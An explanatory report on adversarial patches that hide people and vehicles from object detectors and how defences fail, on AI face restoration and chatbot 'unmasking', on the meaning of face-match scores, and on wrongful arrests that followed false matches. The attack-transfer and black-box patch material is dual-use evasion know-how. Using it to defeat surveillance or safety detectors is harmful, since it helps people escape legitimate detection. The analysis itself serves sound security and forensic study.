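Patterns computed on one detector vary widely in how well they work against others. The car texture computed on YOLOv3 cut the AP of Faster R-CNN from 0.57 to 0.02, but it cut the AP of two larger models pretrained on broad collections of data only from 0.90 to 0.74 (DINO) and from 0.94 to 0.67 (GLIP). The infrared patch hid 81% of people from YOLOv5 but only 24% from YOLOv8. Yan and colleagues computed one clothing pattern on Faster R-CNN and got 96% against the closely related Mask R-CNN, 56% against YOLOv9 and 40% against YOLOv3. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 reached 67%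 on YOLOv8 itself but 14% on YOLOv9, so transfer can be poor even between detectors that share the YOLO name.

A likely reason is that a patch exploits particular features a network has learned, and networks with similar designs and training data learn similar features. A defender gains some protection by using an uncommon model, though it could vanish if the model leaked.

To make a pattern rely less on one model's peculiarities, some attackers average the score over several altered copies of that model, much as they average over camera angles. Others work without seeing inside the target. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) deals with detectors that reveal only their scores. The attacker's computer repeatedly changes the patch, submits the picture and keeps the changes that lower the score. The paper reports a small pilot in which printed patches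 repeatedly caused errors from different viewpoints. This kind of attack requires a detector that will answer many queries. Attackers can easily query a product on sale, but querying the software on an enemy's drone is much harder unless they get hold of one.

### Commercial cars

Cars that read traffic signs offer a rare chance to test attacks on finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition system on real roads, although the researchers had no access to that system's software.

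*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested existing attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but most did not carry over to the others, and the overall success rate was much lower than people had expected from academic tests. The 2019 result could therefore be correct for the car tested but a poor guide to other cars.

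The later paper suggests that one cause is spatial memorisation, its term for the common practice in commercial systems of storing a sign's position once the sign has been recognised. Tests on single pictures would miss this effect. Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign in 90% of video frames, and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach only 12% of the time (0.9^20), because the system needs to recognise the sign only once to store it. Storing positions also helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that does not exist. A fake that succeeds in 10% of frames would register at least once in 88% of approaches. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the actual figures would be less extreme, but a frame-by-frame success rate still overstates how well hiding attacks work and understates how well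 attacks that add a false sign work.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled pictures of patched objects to the training data. As with a drone's detector retrained on painted trucks, a new pattern can still defeat the retrained detector. How much ordinary accuracy is lost depends on the detector and the patterns chosen. A network that has learned to report a person despite a strange pattern across the chest needs less evidence to report one, so it may produce more false positives on coats, posters and shop dummies. Engineers can discover this only by testing the retrained detector on scenes without patches. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) find that research on defences for surveillance is fragmented, and note that a defence against one type of pattern or sensor often fails on another.

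Patch detection looks for the pattern and removes or blanks that part of the picture before the main detector runs. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a version light enough to run on the small computers inside cameras and drones. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common patches are. If a patch detector flags 1% of ordinary pictures, and one picture in 100,000 contains a patch, then at most one flag in about 1,000 is correct. Each false flag can blank out a harmless logo, or part of a real target that the main detector would otherwise have found.

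Patch detectors also have to recognise patterns unlike those in their training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains detectors on one patch and tests them on others, with image noise added in some trials. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that printable decals may be harder to locate than the patches researchers usually test, because decals contain less fine detail, but they did not try any defences. An attacker can also design a pattern with the known defences in mind. According to its full title, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) shows that this works in the physical world.

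Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the picture with blank masks and classifies each masked version. The masks are large and numerous enough that at least one must cover any patch up to a stated size. If the classifier gives the correct answer for every possible pair of masks, no patch up to that size can make the defence give a wrong answer. Ordinary classifiers make too many mistakes on masked pictures for this to work well. On German traffic signs, the original method could guarantee correct answers for only 1.7% of pictures with one network and 4.8% with another.

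*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training the networks on masked pictures as well as ordinary ones gave guarantees for 53.5% and 60.0% of pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, but the defense needs a lot of computing time because each picture requires 666 runs of the network. The guarantee applies only to patches that cover up to 2.4% of the picture, and a patterned shirt or a fully painted car covers far more of the object than that. The study also added all its patches digitally.

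Checking for detections across several frames can also help, because a pattern that hides someone in one frame may fail in the next, but the benefit depends heavily on the system's rule for acting on detections. The gun detectors that wait for several successive detections before raising an alert would make it easier for someone wearing a patch to avoid detection. If a pattern leaves a 10% chance of detection in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of detection in all five frames of a given run is 1 in 100,000. A system that starts to follow a person after a single detection would do much better against the patch, but it would also follow more false positives. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend judging attacks by whether the system loses track of a person over a whole sequence, rather than by single frames.

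Adding a thermal camera can make evasion harder, because a pattern of printed colours may have no effect on it. A person who appears in the thermal picture but not in the visible one could therefore be wearing a patch. Treating every such mismatch as an alert would cause false alarms in ordinary use, since a visible camera also misses people in the dark, and a thermal camera may miss them against a warm wall. Researchers have also begun to design clothing that works against both kinds of camera, including garments whose wearer can switch the thermal effect on and off. A guard could watch someone in such clothing for some time without seeing a mismatch.

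## Poor data and the attempt to repair it

Distance, darkness and movement spoil surveillance pictures even when no one has used an adversarial patch. Police, lawyers and members of the public often try to repair such pictures with software before using them to search a database or showing them in court. This repair, which engineers call restoration, can turn a grey smudge into a sharp face that may not belong to the person the camera recorded.

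### What a poor picture does to a recogniser

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) measured these scores with ArcFace, a widely used program whose scores run from −1 to 1. Good photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. Both groups had a standard deviation of 0.08, so the two averages were more than eight standard deviations apart.

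Blur and low resolution remove some of the features that match scores depend on. Scores for two images of the same person fall, and the highest scores for images of different people usually fall too. If the threshold stays the same, the system misses more people but makes fewer false matches.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested facial recognition on computer-generated faces, which let them degrade the same face in exact steps. From a pool of 50,000 faces, they drew a database of 167 that roughly matched the US population by race and gender. They searched it with 167 degraded pictures, 83 of faces in the database and 84 of faces that were not. They repeated the draw 256 times, changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution one at a time.

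Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also cause many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Black women had the most errors overall. As the pictures deteriorated, the racial and gender gaps narrowed for false positives but widened for misses.

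According to the paper's discussion, both kinds of error increase with degradation, but its results for false positives contradict this. A separate experiment supports those results. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) shrank photographs of real people to 28 pixels across and enlarged them again. A recogniser trained on sharp faces made fewer false matches on these images than at full resolution, in all four ethnic groups. At 14 pixels, every recogniser they tested rejected more than 90% of pairs of images of the same person.

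A lower rate of false matches offers little protection in an investigative search, because the search has no score threshold. If a blurred picture scores poorly against the right person's photograph, a stranger may rank first on the candidate list. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) tested facial recognition systems on simulated police lineups with poor-quality images or partly hidden faces. Accuracy was as low as 65%, compared with 95% or more in earlier tests.

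### Why lost detail cannot be computed back

Suppose a camera records one coarse pixel where a better camera would have recorded a block of four. If the four have brightness values of 10, 30, 20 and 40, the coarse pixel records their average, 25. Four pixels of 25 each would give the same result, although the first block might show the edge of a nostril and the second bare skin. With whole-number brightness values, 176,851 different blocks average exactly 25.

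Software that enlarges the picture has to choose one of them. Let x be the original block and y the recorded average. By Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

P(y | x) is 1 for every block that averages 25 and 0 for every other block. The recording therefore rules out most blocks but gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining 176,851. The choice among them depends on the prior, P(x), which reflects how common each pattern was in the software's training pictures. Neighbouring pixels can narrow the choice, but each is also an average.

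PULSE, a program from Duke University, became a well-known example in 2020. It searched the output of a face generator for a sharp face that would match the pixelated input when shrunk. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. That face did well on the program's own test because shrinking it gave roughly the same coarse pixels. The generator's prior probably contributed. Cuellar and colleagues used a later generator of the same family, and labelling software classed 73% of the faces it produced as white and 5% as Black.

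Information theory makes the limit general. Let W be the identity of the person, Y the recorded picture and X̂ the restored one. If the software works only from Y, the three form a chain, W → Y → X̂, and the data-processing inequality applies:

I(W; X̂) ≤ I(W; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing a recording cannot make it more informative about who was in front of the camera. A better model represents faces in general more accurately, but it adds no evidence about this particular face unless photographs of the person were in its training data, as a celebrity's may be. The model can then use information from outside the recording.

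Restoration may still help a recogniser despite the inequality. Software trained only on sharp faces may fail to use information that a blurred picture still contains, much as a person may struggle to read mirror writing until someone flips it. Finding out whether restoration improves matching in practice therefore requires experiments.

### Realistic or accurate

Restoration has two goals that are easy to confuse. The output should be close to the original, and it should look like a real photograph. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the goals conflict whenever the recording has lost information. They define the best achievable realism for a given level of error as:

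P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Δ is the difference between a restored picture and its original, and D is the largest average difference allowed. d is the distance between the restored pictures as a group and real pictures as a group, and the minimum is taken over all possible restoration methods. A method that has reached this limit can improve its accuracy or its realism only by worsening the other.

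Suppose, for example, that a single pixel in the original was either black (0) or white (100), with equal probability, and that the recording contains no information about which.

| Restored value | Mean squared error | Resemblance to real pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 2,500 | Poor, since no real pixel is grey |
| 25 or 75 at random | 3,125 | Better |
| 0 or 100 at random | 5,000 | Perfect |

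The safest answer is a grey that never occurs in reality, and the most realistic answer is a coin toss. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for squared error that produces all three rows:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the smallest possible error, here 2,500. P* is the distance between the safest outputs and real pixels, here 50, and P is the largest such distance the user will accept. Perfect realism requires P = 0, which raises the error to 2,500 + 50² = 5,000. Likewise, a cautious method for reconstructing faces returns a blur, because it averages all the faces that fit the recording. A method that returns a sharp face has picked one of them.

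Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result about uncertainty. They measure the uncertainty inherent in a recording as:

N(X | Y) = e^(2h(X | Y)/d) / (2πe)

Here d is the number of values in the picture, and h(X | Y) is the entropy, or spread, of the originals that could have produced the recording. The uncertainty of the restoration error is at least this large for any method, and at least twice as large for a method whose output is perfectly realistic. In large pictures, a small gain in realism can add a lot of uncertainty. Viewers are nevertheless likely to think the more realistic restoration is more certain, because a sharp picture looks more trustworthy than a blurred one. Engineers call convincing but false details in a restored picture hallucinations.

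Restoration can also remove things that were really there. Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures drawn from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 identical blanks, then computed the most probable original for each. As the noise increased, more of the answers were blank, because the digits all differed and the blank was the most common single picture. If a school cleaned up its corridor video this way before running a gun detector, a few dark pixels in someone's hand could turn into a phone because phones are more common than guns.

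Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add correct classification to the two existing goals of image restoration, low error and realism. They prove that restoration error, departure from realism and the classification error rate cannot all be minimised at once. An image restored to look good to people may therefore be a poor choice for automated recognition.

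### How police have edited probe images

In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and a police search with the picture found no useful candidates. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with photographs of Harrelson instead. From the results they picked someone they thought resembled the suspect and gave the name to the investigating officers, and an arrest for petty theft followed.

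The search had ranked the people in the database by their resemblance to Harrelson. Its only information about the suspect was one detective's impression.

New York police presentations also describe edits to the suspect's own picture. Detectives replaced an open mouth with the lips of a model they found through Google, and closed eyes with a stranger's open ones. They mirrored half a face to make a whole one, built a missing cheek and chin with a copying tool, and merged photographs of two people who looked alike. Cuellar and colleagues argue that testing the algorithm alone is not enough, citing a similar case in which an officer pasted features from sharp pictures onto a poor one.

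These edits can cause a second error. The recogniser treats pasted or generated pixels just like recorded ones, so a high score may mean only that somebody in the database has a mouth like the one added to the picture. The score can correctly measure resemblance to the edited picture and still provide little evidence of who the suspect is. Cleaning up a poor picture may also make false matches more likely. Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives were most common with pictures of near-original quality, although they did not test edited pictures.

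Checking the candidate against the original recording is sensible but will not catch every error, because a picture with little detail can match many faces. The original may also have lost or gained detail before police received it. In one case that ended in an arrest, police searched with a photograph of a screen. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) warns that cameras that use generative AI can add invented detail when they take a picture. It considers most of these additions harmless so far, since they mainly sharpen edges and textures, but some can change what a picture appears to show.

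### Sharpened and unmasked suspects

Anyone can now do this kind of editing with a chatbot. After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, an "AI-enhanced" version of a grainy surveillance photograph circulated widely. Social media users doubted that police had arrested the right man, because his mugshot did not match the enhanced picture. According to Cooper and Farid, the software had invented nearly all the facial features in it.

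In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. Users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask and ran the result through a reverse image search, which led them to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Grok had drawn a plausible lower face, and the search had found somebody who resembled it.

Cooper and Farid then tested unmasking on known faces by removing the lower half of 400 portraits and asking chatbots to complete them. Gemini's versions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.52 and ChatGPT's 0.34, while Grok's averaged 0.51 on the 80 portraits it completed. Two real photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, even though they differed in pose and lighting, whereas the completed portraits matched their originals in both.

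A harder test used 91 US senators whom photographers had pictured in medical masks. ChatGPT and Gemini removed the masks, and ArcFace compared the results with the senators' official portraits:

| False match rate allowed | Two real photographs: misses | Unmasked face and portrait: misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0049% | 52.3% |

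The figures in the middle column come from only 100 pairs, too few to measure such small rates directly, so they must depend on a fitted curve. They still differ greatly from those in the last column, and a second recogniser gave similar results. Searching a large database requires the strictest of these thresholds, at which the system would miss about half of the unmasked people who were in the database.

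The result also depends on chance, because a chatbot draws a different face each time. In 100 attempts at one senator's face, ChatGPT's scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 and averaged 0.42. That average is close to the one-in-a-million threshold implied by the scores of different people, so the same request would have succeeded about half the time. Someone who kept trying until a search returned a name would also increase the chance of a false match.

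The study does not report how the masked photographs would have scored without unmasking, so it is unclear whether the invented lower face helped or hurt. In NIST's tests, which used different pictures and algorithms, the best algorithms failed on only about 5% of masked pairs.

### Does restoration improve matching?

Developers of restoration software have warned against using it to identify people. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a method for restoring faces, says that no method preserves identity perfectly and that the change will mislead anyone who tries to recognise the subject from the restored image.

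Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, measured the effect on lineups of six photographs, one of the right person and five of the people who looked most similar to the software. They processed all six photographs with programs that turn the head to face the camera, sometimes followed by a sharpening program called CodeFormer. The table shows how often each recogniser picked the right person:

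| Processing | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| 3D reconstruction (NextFace) | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| Generated frontal view (CFR-GAN) | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Every treatment reduced accuracy, although the faces often looked better. The test was harsher than police practice in that it altered good photographs as well as poor ones.

Restoring only the difficult cases worked better. The combination of CFR-GAN and CodeFormer corrected 31.9% of the lineups that ArcFace had got wrong. Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict which lineups would fail, and report 92.8% accuracy when they restored only those. That figure may be too optimistic, because it is about what they would get if restoration corrected 31.9% of the failures and spoiled none of the successes. A real classifier should select some successful lineups that restoration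 then spoils.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports a much larger gain, 55.4 percentage points. It used artificially degraded photographs and a single recogniser, and acknowledges that real forensic pictures often have several defects that interact unpredictably. A gain of that size is possible if the degradation makes the recogniser fail but leaves enough information for the restoration program to use.

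Luevano and colleagues show why results on artificial damage may not carry over. They trained a small recogniser on faces they had shrunk to various sizes. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially degraded test pictures but the worst on TinyFace, a collection of faces that real cameras had captured at low resolution. Their results on TinyFace, where the search covered about 157,000 pictures, also include restoration:

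| Recogniser | Treatment | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Large | None | 71.1% |
| Large | Learned restoration only | 52.2% |
| Large | Best restoration, with a further adaptation step | 64.7% |
| Small | None | 59.7% |
| Small | Learned restoration only | 44.0% |
| Small | Trained on faces shrunk to 56 pixels | 61.4% |
| Small | Trained on faces shrunk to 28 pixels | 57.2% |

Restoring the images lowered accuracy even though the restoration model was trained with a penalty for changing the person's identity. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) offers a likely reason. Modern recognisers already tolerate many distortions, so an image that looks bad to people may not be a problem for the software.

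Changing the recogniser worked better than restoring the images. Training on mildly degraded faces gained nearly two points, and the large recogniser, which had also trained on more data, did much better still without restoration. Neither the 56-pixel nor the 28-pixel training consistently narrowed the differences in false match rates between ethnic groups.

Given these experiments, a developer who claims that restoration helps should show that it gives better results than the unprocessed picture, on real surveillance images and with the recogniser that police will use.

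### Processing that can help

Several frames of video can contain information that a single frame lacks. Suppose the four pixels from the earlier example form a square, with 10 and 30 above 20 and 40. If the camera moves right by one fine pixel, the coarse pixel covers the 30, the 40 and two pixels from the next block. If both of those are 25, the new average is 30. The flat block of 25s would have given 25 again, so the second frame rules it out. Averaging 16 frames also cuts random noise to a quarter, if the noise is independent from frame to frame and the software can line up the faces.

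For this reason, *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) combines features from several poor pictures of one person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (Dos Santos, 2026) takes a similar approach and reports better recognition on two standard face datasets. Both methods still generate a sharp face, so they fill any remaining gaps with patterns learned in training. The pictures must also all show the same person, because accidentally mixing two people could produce a face that belongs to neither.

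A known blur is easier to undo than an unknown one. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) represents a surveillance picture as:

y = (x ∗ k)↓ + n

Here x is the original, k the blur, ↓ the loss of resolution and n the noise. The paper treats the blur and noise as unknown, and its method fills in missing detail that the paper itself calls hallucination. If engineers know k, perhaps from a test shot with the same camera, they can partly reverse it. A picture is a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and blur weakens each by a known factor K. Leaving aside the loss of resolution, dividing the recorded pattern Y by K gives:

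Y / K = X + N / K

If the blur reduced a pattern to a tenth of its contrast, reversing the blur by division restores the pattern but also multiplies the noise by ten. No formula can recover a pattern that the blur erased. For example, a horizontal blur that averages 20 neighbouring pixels erases stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. According to *Boosting Cross-Quality Face Verification using Blind Face Restoration* (2023), methods designed for a known distortion have been effective. However, street cameras seldom come with a measurement of the blur.

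### Enhanced pictures in court

Forensic analysts also enlarge pictures, but they use methods whose results another analyst can reproduce exactly. Nearest-neighbour enlargement turns each pixel into a block of identical copies. Bilinear and bicubic enlargement use fixed formulas to calculate new pixels from neighbouring ones. The results may look blocky or soft, but they contain no detail from other pictures.

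A murder case in Washington state tested whether a court would accept AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka, accused of shooting five people outside a Seattle bar in 2021 and killing three of them, claimed self-defence. A ten-second phone video of the shooting was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence wanted to show the jury a version that a videographer had sharpened with a commercial AI program from Topaz Labs.

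CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* summarises the expert evidence. The videographer did not know what pictures the program's models had trained on or whether they used generative AI. The prosecution's forensic video analyst, Grant Fredericks, testified that the program had added about sixteen times the original number of pixels and changed the shapes and colours of objects. He cited the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US body that publishes forensic guidance, which recommends nearest-neighbour enlargement for small objects and warns that analysts may struggle to identify and replicate the steps of a machine-learning method.

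Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024 under the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a technique. The program was popular with film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge held the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the AI model, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). The trial court's decision concerned the method's reliability, so the judge did not need to decide whether any particular detail in the enhanced video was false.

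Puloka's lawyers disclosed the enhancement because they wanted the jury to see it. Police who sharpen a face only to generate a lead may never show the picture to anyone. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that prosecutors may not disclose such processing to the defence and that the police report may not mention it. A defendant who doesn't know that the search used an invented cheek or chin can't challenge it. To make a challenge possible, police would have to keep the original recording, the edited version and a record of every step between them.

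## What a face match score means in a police search

When police search a database with a recording, original or edited, the software returns a set of faces with scores, and officers have to decide what the scores mean. In Florida, a 93% score helped lead police to arrest a man who lived more than 300 miles from the crime. Prosecutors later cleared him.

### From a picture to a name

UK police forces run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures of people in police custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The probe image usually comes from a security camera, phone, dashboard camera, doorbell or social media post.

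A neural network turns the face in the probe image into its list of numbers, called a template, and the system compares this with the template of every stored picture. A common measure of similarity is the cosine:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two templates, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 for templates with the same pattern and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A vendor can convert it to any other scale, such as 0% to 100%.

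The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that engineers train a network by showing it pairs of pictures and adjusting its settings so that the score rises when both show the same person and falls when they do not. The network learns to rank likely matches above unlikely ones, but this training does not tie a score of 0.93 to any particular chance that the match is correct.

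The software sorts the records by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. In the Police National Database, a trained operator compares these faces with the probe image by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. That officer looks at the pictures again and is supposed to seek other evidence before acting, because official policy treats the result as intelligence rather than evidence. Both visual reviews, like the software's ranking, depend on how alike the faces look, so only the other evidence can show that a lookalike is the wrong person.

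### How a list fills with strangers

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of ten million records produces an average of ten false matches:

expected false matches = records × false match rate = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

The ten strangers appear even if the offender is not in the database. If false matches occur independently, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. If the offender is in the database half the time, and scores above the threshold in 90% of those cases, searches return an average of 0.45 correct candidates and ten wrong ones. About 4% of the candidates would be the offender.

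An investigative search has no threshold, or minimum match score, so an operator who asks for 50 faces gets 50 strangers if the offender has never been in custody. Published accuracy figures often describe a much stricter search. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains that NIST measured misses at a threshold that produced a false match in only 0.3% of searches for people who were not in the database. An algorithm can do very well on that test and still return a list of strangers when police search without a threshold.

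A bigger database also tends to contain a better lookalike. Cooper and Farid's measurements of the ArcFace program, in which pictures of different people had an average score of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08, give a rough idea of the effect. If those scores followed a bell curve, the most similar stranger would typically score as follows:

| Faces in the database | Typical score of the most similar stranger |
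|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 |
| 10 million | 0.46 |

Good photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, so a true match would still stand out if the probe image were clear. If the image were blurred, the match's score could fall into the range for strangers. Real databases also contain siblings, including twins, who can score far higher than a bell curve predicts.

The operator has a harder task than telling two random people apart, because the search returns only the few faces, out of millions, that look most like the person in the search photo. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a human check may not be enough, since the software is often more accurate than people and its errors tend to occur in difficult cases.

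### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

A face match score measures how closely a person resembles the picture, and any number of people can resemble the same picture. A search might return two men, one with a score of 93% and the other with 91%. These scores cannot be the chances that each man is the person in the picture, because they add up to 184%. At most one of the men can be the right one, so the chances cannot total more than 100%, and some of that must go to the possibility that the right man is not on the list.

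A score could become a probability if somebody tested it on searches like those the police run, with known answers. Among all the candidates with a score of 93%, 93% would have to be the right person. Any gap between the two figures is calibration error, which the table shows for an invented test with 1,000 candidates:

| Displayed score | Candidates | Right person | Share correct | Calibration error |
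|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 33 points |
| 85% | 300 | 45 | 15% | 70 points |
| 75% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 73 points |

The expected calibration error, which weights each error by the number of candidates, is about 68 percentage points. The scores are still useful because candidates with higher scores are correct more often. Engineers could fix the display by replacing 93% with 60%, 85% with 15% and 75% with 2%, but the new figures would apply only to similar searches. If the police started using poorer pictures, or searching for people who were less likely to be in the database, the share of correct candidates at each score would change.

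A likelihood ratio avoids part of this problem by describing only the comparison:

likelihood ratio = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people)

Suppose that, for pictures of this quality, 5% of same-person pairs score about 93%, and so does one in two million pairs of strangers. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.0000005, or 100,000. An examiner could report that the score is 100,000 times more probable if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. The chance that the candidate is the offender then depends on how many other people could have been:

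| Possible offenders before the search | Odds on the candidate before | Odds after | Chance of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million people in a region | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 people in a town | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 people with a key to the building | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The top row agrees with the earlier arithmetic, since about five strangers in ten million would score around 93%. The same score can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on the rest of the case.

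The ratio also has to come from tests on strangers from the candidate's demographic group. If people in that group reach a score of 93% with strangers' pictures 100 times as often as average, the ratio falls from 100,000 to 1,000, and the chance that the match is correct in the town example drops from 50% to about 1%.

### Arrests in the United States

The man with the 93% score was Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers. Police were looking for someone who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that they searched with what Dillon's lawyers call grainy surveillance photos. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up and told police he was a regular customer.

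Dillon says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Licence plate cameras had no record of his car near the scene, and his text messages indicated an ordinary day at work. Officers could have considered the 300-mile distance, which the similarity score could not reflect, but they obtained a warrant anyway. Police arrested him in August 2024, and he had to pay for bail and a lawyer before prosecutors cleared him.

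Distance was also an obvious warning sign in the case of Angela Lipps. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. The Federation of American Scientists describes what appears to be the same case without naming her. In its account, police accused a Tennessee grandmother of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and arrested her while she was looking after four children. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

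Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the identification came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked similar, but did not check whether she had been in Maryland. Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

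Police arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019 and Michael Oliver in Detroit that July after false matches. The first case to become widely known was that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after a search with a poor surveillance picture. When the ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021, supporters of the technology called his arrest an isolated mistake, despite the two earlier arrests.

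Yu and Wessler's 2026 count has reached fourteen people. They include Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. Most of the fourteen are Black, but Dillon and Lipps are white.

The ACLU's list of fourteen cases omits one that the ACLU had described earlier. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) describes a lawsuit by Harvey Murphy, who alleges that a false match led Houston police to arrest him. Adding him would bring the total to fifteen. Biometric Update also gives a total of fifteen, but it counts Dillon as the fifteenth case, and the ACLU's fourteen already include him. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine cases as of March 2026.

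The ACLU's count includes only publicly known arrests that followed an erroneous match. It omits people who never learned that police had used the software, and people police questioned but did not arrest. It also omits the Jacksonville supermarket manager whose photographs an offender had used, because the software matched the manager's face correctly.

The ACLU's national count of fourteen mistaken arrests cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a face search. New York police alone made 2,878 in the first five years they used the technology. If 1% of those were mistaken, that would be about 29 people in one city, roughly twice the ACLU's national total. There is no evidence that the rate was 1%, but the ACLU's count does not rule it out.

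### Why a line-up around a lookalike proves little

Dillon's arrest appeared to rest on two pieces of evidence, a software match and an eyewitness. Line-ups played a similar part in at least seven of the ACLU's fourteen cases. Police usually put the candidate's photograph among five "fillers", pictures of people they do not suspect. If the software has found an innocent lookalike, his picture probably resembles the offender more than the fillers do, because the software selected it from millions for that resemblance. A witness who expects to see the offender may then choose the lookalike.

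A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the identification. Suppose a witness picks the offender 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks somebody 60% of the time when he is not. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, he receives a sixth of the mistaken choices, so the witness picks him 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the witness's choice is 60 / 10, or 6. If the suspect is a lookalike who draws five sixths of the mistaken choices, the witness picks him 50% of the time and the ratio is only 1.2.

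If the odds against the candidate's guilt were ten to one before the line-up, the fair version would raise the chance that he was guilty to about 38% and the version with the lookalike to only about 11%, though the witness may be equally confident in both.

According to the ACLU, James White, then Detroit's police chief, acknowledged after his force's third known wrongful arrest involving a face match that going straight from a search to a line-up can taint the line-up by presenting "a person who looks most like the suspect". Telling officers to investigate further does not help if they count such a line-up as further investigation.

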